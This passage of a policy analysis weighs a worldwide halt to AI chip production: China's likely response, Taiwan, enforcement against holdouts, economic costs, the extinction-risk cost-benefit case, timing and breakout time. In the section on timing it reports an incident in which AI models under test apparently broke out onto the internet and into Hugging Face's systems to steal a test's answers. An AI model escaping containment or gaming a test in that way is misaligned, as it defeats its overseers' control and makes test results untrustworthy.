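| 4 million in 2029, then 15 million a year | 25.5 million | 2031 |

The last row uses the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range of 12 to 18 million for Huawei in 2030. A participant in the discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it may have mastered EUV by then and has fewer problems with electricity supply.

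At first, a Western halt would slow China down. Without one, if the market kept growing and China kept its 10% share, it would receive about 8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, or 16 times what its own factories would make under the assumptions above. But a halt would also give China a stronger incentive to build up its chip industry. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the present export controls to have both effects, causing a shortage now and faster development of Chinese chips later.

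These dates are for total computing power, and China could lead in AI sooner. If the Chinese government gathered half of the country's 5 million H100-equivalents for one project, it could train a model with about 10^28 FLOP in four months. That matches the largest training run an American company could do with 5% of the world's chips. The project would be slow and unpopular because China would have to take chips from many companies and link dozens of sites, but America's larger number of chips wouldn't prevent it.

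A halt in chip production is much less risky for the West than a pause in training, because American developers could continue to improve their models on existing chips. If they also stopped training, Chinese developers could catch up in a period equal to their current lag. That lag is perhaps three to 15 months, judging by Epoch AI's estimates for open models, many of which are Chinese. Krueger says most Americans would still support a pause by American companies.

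The West could also end its halt if Chinese production grew faster than expected. A fab that had switched to phone chips could deliver AI chips again after about seven months. In the scenario where Chinese output doubles every year, China's stock would not reach half of America's until late 2031, which leaves more than a year to respond. Western governments would need reliable figures on Chinese production to make this decision. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs better information about China's compute even to enforce its existing rules.

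### Would China accept a mutual freeze?

A joint halt would avoid most of these problems. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why one country cannot slow AI down alone. The outcome depends mostly on whether each government would rather have both countries stop or only its rival. A government that would rather have only its rival stop will keep going whatever the rival does. Since the rival reasons in the same way, both continue, even if both would prefer stopping together to continuing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma. But a government that believes advanced AI would endanger its own country, whoever built it, prefers that both stop. It will stop if it can be confident that the other has stopped too, so good inspections might be enough for an agreement.

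There are several reasons to think China would accept:

- It is behind and could fall further behind. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares American computing power with everything available to Chinese companies, including chips they rent abroad. If the United States strictly enforced its controls, its advantage would double to 12-fold in 2027. By 2030 it could be 17-fold if Chinese factories expanded slowly, or 5-fold if they expanded quickly. A freeze at about 7-fold would protect China from the worst of these outcomes.
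- It would give up little current production. Huawei accounts for only about 3% of the AI computing power that the world's factories are adding this year.
- The Communist Party puts great weight on political control and has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody can control. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. That promise cost neither country anything and involved no inspections, so it is only weak evidence.

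China's strongest reason to refuse a freeze is that it would make America's advantage permanent. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it "permanently in second place". A freeze would also come just as China's memory makers are starting to produce HBM in quantity. The Chinese government has spent years trying to make the country independent of foreign chips and has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's. It might also suspect that American inspectors were gathering secrets for use in later export controls.

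A freeze at present holdings therefore looks like a poor offer to China. Negotiators could improve it by letting China add more chips. To narrow the American advantage from about 7-fold to 3-fold, China would need another 7 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what the world is producing this year. American politicians would find that hard to accept. Krueger's plan to dismantle existing hardware would treat the two countries more equally, since both would end up with almost no chips, but the United States would give up seven times as many as China.

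The United States could also use threats. Goldstein and Salib say it must be ready to throttle trade with China to get an agreement. Tighter chip controls would serve the same purpose. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many advocates of tough controls believe the United States can safely limit its own AI development only if it also slows China's. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others reply that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to do without American chips. Both could be right, since controls matter most in the next few years and Chinese factories matter more after that. That would be a reason to negotiate soon, while American pressure is strongest.

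China can make threats too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which carmakers and weapons makers need, and its export restrictions in 2025 quickly caused shortages abroad.

Recent American policy gives China reason to doubt both the threats and the offers. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development. In November, days before President Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers. Yet the government had also been allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. Rhodium Group expects the administration to keep to a muddled course between trade and strict controls, partly because it worries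 about Chinese retaliation.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the chips that a halt would stop, but it has little say in whether one happens. China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state, so Taiwan would probably take part through a separate arrangement, as it does with nuclear inspectors. It already restricts sales to Chinese chipmakers, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of companies that need a permit to buy strategic goods. According to Epoch AI, the controls came too late to stop TSMC from making many of the logic dies for Huawei's best AI chip of 2025.

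A halt could make Taiwan less safe if China continued production. Taiwan would lose some of the protection it gets from the world's dependence on its chips, and China would gain computing power relative to everyone else.

A mutual halt could also make a war over Taiwan less likely. In an unrestricted race, Chinese leaders might come to see Taiwan's factories as the source of an American advantage they could not match. A blockade of the island would cut off most of the world's new AI chips, imposing something close to a production halt on the West while China's own factories kept working. A mutual halt would remove this motive. But China has older and deeper reasons for wanting Taiwan, and it would lose a great deal of trade in a blockade, so AI chips would probably not be the deciding factor.

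China would gain much less from capturing the factories, because ASML could stop servicing their EUV machines and could probably disable them remotely.

### Dealing with countries that refuse

Countries other than the United States and China bought about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022. An 18% share of the stock at the end of this year would be about 9 million H100-equivalents. Most of these countries could not make more chips. A government that stayed outside the agreement would have to manage with the chips it had, and members could refuse it spare parts, software updates and access to their cloud services. Members could also offer rewards for joining, such as guaranteed access to approved AI models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises help with civilian nuclear power.

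Members would also have to keep outsiders from building new factories. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that watching a small number of key suppliers would be enough to prevent a secret supply chain. *AI Breakout Time* adds that inspectors can track sales of $400 million EUV machines much more easily than sales of $40,000 chips. That makes the machines a good target for controls, but controlling them would not stop a country that already has older machines and is willing to accept worse chips. *The Closing Window* raises the more speculative possibility that a new manufacturing method could make AI chips without giant factories. If that happened, controls on today's suppliers would be much less useful.

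China already has a chipmaker, SMIC, so other countries could slow its production but probably not stop it. They could stop servicing SMIC's foreign machines and cut off the chemicals it imports. Broader economic sanctions might increase the pressure, but North Korea built nuclear weapons under sanctions. China's economy is far larger than North Korea's and much more important to the countries that would impose the sanctions.

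Some advocates would go further. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* called on governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Governments have used sabotage and bombing against nuclear programs, with mixed results:

- In 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. Iraq responded with a larger and secret enrichment program, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.
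- The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and later installed many more.
- In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. For months afterward, international inspectors could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium.

During a worldwide halt, a country without its own factories could not replace destroyed chips, so a single strike on them would have a more lasting effect than one on centrifuges. But the strike would come too late if the owner had already trained a dangerous model and copied its weights elsewhere. The Iranian case suggests that a strike could also end cooperation with inspectors and lead the government to scatter its remaining chips.

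None of those countries had nuclear weapons when they came under attack, whereas China has several hundred warheads. A strike on a Chinese data center or chip factory could start a nuclear war, one of the disasters AI safety advocates are trying to avoid. The threat of a strike might prevent cheating without any attack, but each side would have to believe the other's threat, and governments often misjudge such threats.

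The evidence for a strike could also be wrong. Suppose the world has 1,000 data centers above 10 megawatts, one of them breaks the agreement, and analysts mistakenly suspect 1% of the honest ones. They would have about ten innocent suspects and one guilty one. Inspectors could visit the sites to find out which one is guilty, but a country outside the agreement would not have to admit them.

*How to Catch a GPU* does not address what governments should do after they discover a violation. A treaty could set out escalating responses, from a demand for an inspection to trade restrictions. Members could probably make these severe enough to work against a small country, but probably not against China or the United States. A halt would therefore last only as long as both of those governments preferred it to a race.

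## Economic costs and other side effects

A halt would probably cost the world economy hundreds of billions of dollars in its first year, and more each year after that as the shortfall in chips grew. Investors would lose much more than that on paper, and much sooner. The expense would make a halt harder for both governments to keep up.

### Lost output

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. At that rate, its data center revenue is around $430 billion a year. Sales of other AI chips bring the total to perhaps $500 billion, or 0.4% of the world's economic output. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that racks of AI chips make up two thirds of the cost of a data center. If companies stopped building AI data centers, investment would therefore fall by roughly $750 billion a year.

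Much of this money and labor would eventually go to other uses, so the lasting loss would be the AI services the missing chips would have provided. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack costs $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at list prices. They conclude that a busy data center brings in about as much revenue each year as it cost to build.

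If factories would otherwise have kept making AI chips at this year's rate, a three-year halt would cause a net loss of roughly $1.1 trillion. The missing chips would have been in use for a year and a half on average and brought in about $3.4 trillion, but the world would save $2.25 trillion by not building the data centers for them. The same calculation for a ten-year halt gives a net loss of about $30 trillion. That figure is much less reliable, because rental prices would surely have fallen as more chips arrived and many of the chips would have worn out, though production would probably have grown.

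A halt would quickly affect the US economy. The economist Jason Furman found that computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imported hardware and attribute about 20% of economic growth over the first nine months of the year to this investment. Both figures reflect only the increase in investment, but a halt would remove the investment itself. If 72% of the $750 billion is spent in the United States, in line with the country's share of AI compute, the lost investment would equal about 1.7% of US output, or about 1% after subtracting imports.

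### Lost share value

Share prices can move sharply without any change in output. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, chip companies and other makers of AI hardware lost more than $500 billion in market value in one day, as 樊 (2026) reports in *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元*. Nobody had proposed limiting chip production, and Nvidia's sales that quarter were double those of a year earlier.

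An actual halt would lower share prices much more. At the start of 2026, the large American companies with medium or high exposure to AI were worth around $20 trillion. If their shares fell by 30%, investors would lose $6 trillion. Part of that would be a transfer to customers, who would keep some of the money that shareholders had expected as profit. But people typically spend 2 to 5 cents less a year for each dollar they lose on shares, so spending would fall by $120 billion to $300 billion a year, or up to about 1% of American output. Together with the lost investment, this could cancel most of a year's normal growth, so a recession would be quite likely but not certain.

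Debt could worsen the economic damage from a halt in chip production. By late October, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including some leases that run for 30 years. The companies could probably cancel some orders for chips that could no longer be made, but they would still owe rent on half-empty buildings. AI companies and their suppliers also finance one another, so one bankruptcy could cause others. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a tally of over $800 billion in such circular deals in the first half of this year.

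When an interviewer told Senator Bernie Sanders that stopping all AI data centers would cause an immediate recession, he replied that investors should have thought of that earlier and added, "Reap what you sow" (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*). That is a fair answer to companies that bet on AI, but the losses would also fall on people who never chose to, such as a retired teacher whose pension fund holds the whole stock market.

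*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an essay in favor of limits on data centers, has a better reply. It accepts that a slowdown would probably lower share prices but argues that a managed fall now is better than an uncontrolled one after companies have borrowed more. It also argues that businesses are years away from fully using the models they already have. If so, the first years of a halt would cost less than the estimates above.

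In *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, Hsiao (2026) suggests that a joint slowdown could ease the financial pressure on AI developers, though there is no public evidence that this was why they called for one.

Compensation, which several advocates support, would move losses from shareholders to taxpayers without reducing the total. Krueger says the "hardwired" pause could avoid "tanking the U.S. economy", but that depends on inference-only chips that can run leading models, and nobody has built such chips yet.

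### Taiwan, South Korea and the server makers

Taiwan would lose the most relative to its income. Its exports equal roughly two thirds of its economic output, and most of them are electronics and computer equipment. TSMC could fill some of its idle capacity with phone and laptop chips, but at lower prices, and the companies that assemble AI servers would have nothing comparable to build.

Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025. During the September sell-off, SK Hynix fell 6.4% and the country's main share index fell 3.3%. Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on new Korean factories, some of which they might no longer need. But memory makers would be better off than server makers, because they could sell ordinary memory to customers who currently can't get enough of it.

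Mexico and Vietnam would lose business too. In 2025 they supplied much of the surge in American server imports, and Mexico's server exports became comparable to its auto parts exports.

### A sudden halt or a gradual one

A gradual halt would harm the economy less than an immediate one, but it would leave the world with more computing power. Factories could retrain workers, builders could finish the sites for which they already had chips, and banks could recognize bad loans over several years. If governments announced that output would fall steadily to zero over two years, the industry would still make another 30 million H100-equivalents in that time, bringing the world's total to 80 million instead of 50 million. Buyers would also hurry to stockpile chips, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American controls of December 2024.

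Governments could avoid some of these costs by stopping chip production immediately but spreading out the financial adjustment, for example with emergency loans to suppliers. Many governments did something similar when they closed businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### What past shortages suggest

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 began when carmakers canceled chip orders early in the pandemic and chip factories gave the capacity to makers of laptops and game consoles. When demand for cars recovered, carmakers could not get the capacity back. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that they built 7.7 million fewer vehicles in 2021 and lost $210 billion in sales, often because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. With fewer new cars on sale, used cars in the United States cost 40% more in January 2022 than a year earlier. Sony could not make enough PlayStation 5s, and graphics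 cards sold for two or three times their list price, partly because cryptocurrency miners also wanted them.

Closing the leading fabs would cause similar problems for phones and laptops. Cars would suffer less, since they mostly use older kinds of chips.

Halting production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips use, would free factory space for ordinary memory and should lower its price. AI caused the memory shortage of 2026, as memory makers moved production to HBM and ordinary memory became scarce and expensive. Micron decided in December 2025 to stop selling memory directly to consumers so that it could supply larger customers. Makers of phones, laptops and consoles have had to pay more for the memory they need.

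Gamers could lose out even if the rules exempted gaming cards. AI companies that could no longer buy data-center chips would start buying gaming cards instead, much as cryptocurrency miners did.

A halt would also relieve the electricity grid. The AI chips made this year need around 20 gigawatts, about as much as 20 large nuclear reactors produce. *Measured from the feed* adds that the environmental footprint of making AI chips is rising steeply, and that a halt would stop that increase.

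### Science, weather forecasting and medicine

Much scientific AI needs few chips. Google trained GraphCast, a weather model, on 32 of its TPUs in about four weeks, and the model can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single TPU. Many of the AI tools that read medical scans are small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. Existing chips could support this work for many years if scientists had access to them.

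The main difficulty for scientists might be getting access to chips. When chips are scarce, companies put them where they earn the most, and *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) predicts that training, serving customers and renting out hardware will compete for them. Universities can't outbid AI companies, but governments could reserve a share of the stock for science. A 1% share would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, about 20 times the size of JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer.

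Large simulations are harder to protect. Laboratories usually replace their supercomputers every five or six years, and many of the newest ones run on AI chips. Exempting them would help but would also be risky. El Capitan's roughly 44,000 AMD chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in just over two months, so inspectors would have to watch such a machine closely. Scher and colleagues would let their agency grant exceptions to the training limits for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe.

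### The price of AI services

A halt would raise the hourly price of renting an AI chip, because demand would keep growing while supply did not. The price of a chatbot's answer might not rise, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given task and companies could also use their chips more fully. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry* cites measurements in which the cost of producing a million tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how busy the chips were.

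AI services of today's quality might therefore keep getting cheaper, though more slowly. Services that use a lot of compute, such as agents that work for hours, would probably become more expensive or harder to get. In a June survey by the bank UBS, 60% of businesses said they were already limiting their spending on AI.

Advocates of a halt often point out that existing chips would keep working. This is a good answer to the fear that AI services would disappear, but it doesn't help a business that was counting on having much more capacity next year, or a country that had not yet bought any chips.

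### Windfalls and power for chip owners

New AI chips cost around $15,000 per H100-equivalent, so replacing the 50 million H100-equivalents in use at the end of this year would cost about $750 billion. If scarcity caused by a halt doubled the price, the chips' owners would receive a windfall of about $750 billion. About $530 billion of that would go to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which own 71% of this computing capacity. Their share prices might still fall, since investors value these companies for growth that a halt would prevent.

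Critics worry more about the lasting effect on competition. A startup could no longer buy its own chips and would have to rent them from a few large companies, which could favor their own AI products or refuse to serve rivals. The investor Michael Burry has dismissed the industry's warnings about AI as a way for big companies to hold down smaller ones. The same imbalance would exist between countries, because the United States would keep most of the chips and many poorer countries would have almost none.

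If limits on production enriched the owners of existing chips, governments could tax their extra profits, as Britain did with oil and gas producers when energy prices rose in 2022. Governments could also require chip owners to rent out part of their capacity at a fair price, much as regulators have long required telephone companies to give competitors access to their networks. Officials would then have to decide what price was fair and who should get the capacity, which would give them a good deal of power too.

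Scher and colleagues reply that power would become far more concentrated without a halt, because one to ten people might control superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. In the meantime, a halt would still strengthen the companies that are already ahead.

### How intrusive the inspections would be

Stopping production by itself would hardly affect most people's privacy. Inspectors would work in a few dozen factories, where they could learn trade secrets but not how people use their computers.

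Checks on existing chips would be more intrusive. The mildest are location checks like those in the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would go much further, with inspectors permanently at data centers, interviews with researchers and, if necessary, remote shutdown. It would allow less physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centers, which would protect secrets but might make other countries suspicious.

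Advocates argue that waiting would make surveillance worse, because once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would also have to control how people run it. That could mean examining what users ask it to do.

Better AI methods would also bring smaller computers under the rules. Scher and colleagues note that if methods improve threefold a year, inspectors must lower the minimum cluster size they monitor by two-thirds each year to keep the same level of safety. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 after three years, and two RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed it. Inspectors would then have to look inside private homes. The same would happen during a halt unless governments also restricted research.

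### Does a 10% risk of extinction justify the cost?

The case for accepting these costs usually starts from the 10% chance of human extinction that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They don't put a price on extinction, but the argument can be written as a simple test. A halt is worth its cost if

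reduction in the chance of extinction × value of what extinction would destroy > cost of the halt

This formula does not include the 10%, which matters only as an upper limit because a halt cannot remove more risk than there is.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites an estimate by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. That is only about $73,000 for each person alive, whereas American agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they decide on safety rules. The paper also puts the cost of a severe economic shock at $16.7 trillion, based on the first three years of the Great Depression. The table shows how many percentage points a halt would have to take off the chance of extinction to be worth its cost.

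| Value placed on each life | Three-year halt ($1.1 trillion) | Depression-sized loss ($16.7 trillion) | Ten-year halt ($30 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73,000 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| $1 million | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| $10 million | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Under most estimates of the value of a life, even a small reduction in risk is enough to justify the cost. The economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to fight the disease, which threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of its people. Jones argues that spending at least 1% of output each year to reduce the risk from AI is easy to justify, even without counting future generations. His argument assumes that the spending would be effective.

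Opponents dispute the probability of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%. Nobody can check these estimates against past cases. If the risk is 0.38%, a ten-year halt would be worth $30 trillion only if it removed almost all of that risk and each life were valued at about $1 million or more.

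A halt might also fail to reduce the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses at one level of capability. If its compute does not grow and it learns nothing about safety, the pause only adds risk, equal to its length in months times the monthly risk at that level. Suppose models like today's had a 0.05% chance each month of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by helping someone make a biological weapon. Ten more years with them would add about six percentage points of risk, and safety research would have to reduce later risks by more than that for the halt to reduce the total risk. The real effect would be more complicated because a halt would slow AI without stopping it, but the world would still spend longer at each level of capability.

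The value of a delay depends on what safety researchers could learn during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a pause because AI has great benefits and he thinks companies can build it safely.

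Those benefits include saving lives. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. A halt would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.07 percentage points, counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today. If AI could prevent 10% of deaths, the halt would have to reduce the risk by 0.7 points to make up for the delay, and if AI could prevent nearly all of them, by about 7.

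The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die of something unless medicine improves enormously. On this view, even a fairly high risk of catastrophe can be worth taking. The comparison leaves out people not yet born. They would lose everything in an extinction but comparatively little from a delay, so anyone who gives them much weight would accept a long halt for a far smaller reduction in risk.

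## When to start, how long to last and how to end it

Governments that agreed to halt AI chip production would still have to decide when to begin, how long to continue and how to resume production. If they began too late, enough chips might already be in use to make dangerous AI, but beginning too early could cost trillions of dollars to delay a danger that was still decades away.

### The case for starting early

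*The Closing Window* lists 15 changes that could cost governments their ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

- **Almost impossible:** better training methods, new kinds of AI that need less compute, the training of a dangerous model, the release of its weights, and the release of AI that can copy itself and run without human help.
- **Difficult:** losing track of existing chips or of new production, training spread over small sites, the failure of research limits, society's dependence on AI, and geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China.
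- **Reversible:** tricks that defeat chip monitoring, AI companies' political influence, refusal to admit inspectors, and unwillingness to punish violators.

The ratings are judgments, but they follow a sensible pattern. The changes in the first group all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy. A production halt limits the supply of chips, so it can delay these changes but not undo them.

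The most important deadline for starting controls would be the training of a dangerous model, since a finished model needs only a few GPUs to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors can concentrate on large clusters until such a model exists, but they would then have to watch small ones too.

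Delay also makes chips harder to track. Inspectors can count new chips at the few factories that make them, but sold chips have gone to thousands of owners, some through smugglers who keep no records. If governments opened a register at the end of this year, they would have about 50 million H100-equivalents to find. If they waited another year, they would have 130 million at the current growth rate. If 1% escaped the search, the hidden stock would be 1.3 million instead of 500,000.

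In July 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggested that an early enough production moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research or existing chips. The estimate assumed the necessary hardware might not exist yet. That assumption is weaker now because the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold this year.

Nobody knows how much hardware is too much. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog. The driver cannot see the edge but knows it is getting closer, which is a good reason to brake early.

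### The case for waiting

The same argument would have supported a halt in 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. People would have lost years of useful AI without, as far as anyone can tell, avoiding a catastrophe. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a reason for caution, but it is not enough on its own to justify stopping this year rather than another.

Waiting could also make the delay more useful. If safety researchers learn most from models close to the dangerous level, governments should save the pause until such models exist. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a similar approach in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The plan depends on governments recognizing the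 right level and stopping there, which Scher doubts they can do.

A frightening incident may not lead to a halt in chip production, although some people expect it to settle the question. Fortune (2026) reports that AI models OpenAI was testing broke out onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The incident alarmed people inside the AI companies, who wanted the government to help because no company could credibly slow down alone, but chip production kept growing. A worse incident might come too late for a halt to help.

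### Building a register first

A middle course is to start tracking chips now and decide later whether to halt production. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments look for existing stockpiles of chips, require the next generation of chips to have location reporting that owners cannot switch off, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. It also suggests keeping chipmaking machines out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections, and posting permanent inspectors at AI companies.

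These steps are a small burden compared with a halt, but they need to come before serious talk of one, because a government that expected inspectors in a year would have that year to hide a data center.

Even with a register, though, a later halt would achieve less, because AI methods would keep improving and the stock of chips would grow to nearly seven times this year's by the end of 2028. A government that wants to keep a halt useful would probably also have to cap production or agree in advance on what would trigger a halt. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments act before AI systems can automate AI research. That may leave little time, given how much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic.

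### What the years are for

Safety researchers would need time to find ways of making advanced AI do what people intend, and more time to test whether those methods keep working. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions only when the field has had years of success and experts agree that its methods work. They would also want strong controls against misuse and a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. Even if researchers solved the technical problem quickly, governments would need years to prepare for mass unemployment and for the power AI could give to a few people.

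Existing chips could support a great deal of safety research during a full production halt. However, the halt would keep engineers from adding the most secure monitoring features, which have to be built into new chips. They could update the software on old chips or attach monitoring devices, but both are easier to tamper with. Governments might therefore want to let factories make a small number of secure replacements.

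### A fixed term or a set of conditions

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* advises readers to ask whether a politician who proposes a data-center ban has a vision of where it all ends up. Most proposals for restricting chips barely address this, and past treaties offer little guidance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that ends once it achieves a stated goal. They mostly set out how a country can leave.

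Finke graded seven ways of ending an agreement that limits AI training:

| Way of ending | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provision for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
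| Creation of one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions left to a later decision | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed term for a halt is simple, and chip companies could plan around it. But the danger might be just as great on the last day as on the first, and developers would spend the final year preparing to race.

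Conditions for ending a halt fit its purpose better, but they are hard to write. AI companies would try to satisfy the wording whether or not their systems were safe, while opponents of AI could keep raising the standard. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have ended too soon.

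Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. After extraordinary events, a country could leave early with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data center took about that long, so the other countries could respond in time.

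Four months' notice of withdrawal would be safer in a production halt than in a limit on training. A country that left a training agreement could use its existing chips at once, but new chips would take about seven months to arrive even from a fab that was already running. The vote after five years is a bigger problem, because any important government could end the halt by refusing to extend it. If ending it required everyone's agreement instead, any one of them could prolong it. The United States and China would probably fight hardest over this rule, because the country that was behind in AI would have more to gain from an early end.

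I know of no good argument for exactly ten years.

 A halt of that length starting in 2027 would have to survive three American presidential elections.

### Breakout time

Another approach, modeled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, is to choose limits that leave enough time to respond if someone breaks them. American officials had estimated that Iran could make enough uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal cut Iran's installed centrifuges by about two thirds and its enriched uranium by 98%, which stretched this breakout time to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by 2023 an American official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

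The deal also limited enrichment to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% that a weapon needs. Most of the work comes early, so enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. AI may be similar, because each stronger model helps researchers build the next. If so, a safe limit would have to be well below the dangerous level.

One proposal applies this idea to AI and aims for a breakout time of at least two to three years. That estimate could be badly wrong, so the extra time is meant to ensure that governments actually have at least one year. Its author thinks AI could be only one or two years from improving itself without human help, so the proposal would require destroying the weights of some of the best current models. Nobody can yet verify that weights have been deleted, and open models only months behind the best ones would remain.

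A production halt alone would fall far short of this target. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, training it would take two years on 40,000 H100s but only about three weeks on Colossus 2, the largest data center. Inspectors might prevent a secret attempt, but a government that openly broke the agreement could use its biggest sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their plan, and say that removing existing chips and the supply chain could extend the breakout time to a decade or more.

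Breakout time can also shrink during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a country six months behind a leader that has paused. The country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years, because compute would have been doubling every six months. In the paper's main example, the burden of the inspections needed to deter cheating outweighs their benefits after about 19 months. The burdens and benefits are invented for illustration, so the 19-month figure is not a forecast. A production halt would keep breakout time from shrinking in this way by stopping the growth in compute.

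### Would AI jump ahead when the halt ended?

A common objection to pausing AI is that the lost progress could return all at once. During a pause in training, researchers would keep improving their methods and factories would keep making chips. When the pause ended, developers could use both to train models far more capable than any before, leaving people less time to adjust than under steady progress. This unused potential is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests measuring it by how much developers could increase training compute if the rules allowed.

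In one online discussion, a critic of pausing estimated that the largest training run after a three-year pause would use about 32,000 times as much effective compute as the largest one before it. The estimate assumes that better chips would give developers 64 times as much compute for their money, better methods would make that compute 64 times as effective, and spending would rise eightfold.

A production halt would change all three parts of this estimate:

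- Methods would still improve, but developers could use each improvement immediately on existing chips. Little would build up unless governments also banned training, or the new methods needed larger clusters than anyone had.
- Chips would not accumulate. Three years of growth at 2.6-fold would multiply the stock by almost 18, while a halt would leave it slightly smaller. At this year's rate of production, factories would then need 20 months to double it.
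- Extra money could not buy chips that nobody had made. Epoch AI also considers a sudden, enormous rise in investment highly unlikely, because the returns are so uncertain.

Better chip designs could still cause a jump in computing power when AI chip production resumes. If gaming cards remained legal and kept tripling in speed every five years, engineers would know how to make chips nine times as fast after a decade. If factories then made as many AI chips as they do now, they would add 270 million H100-equivalents a year, over five times the existing stock. Progress would probably be slower, because AI chip sales now fund much of the research.

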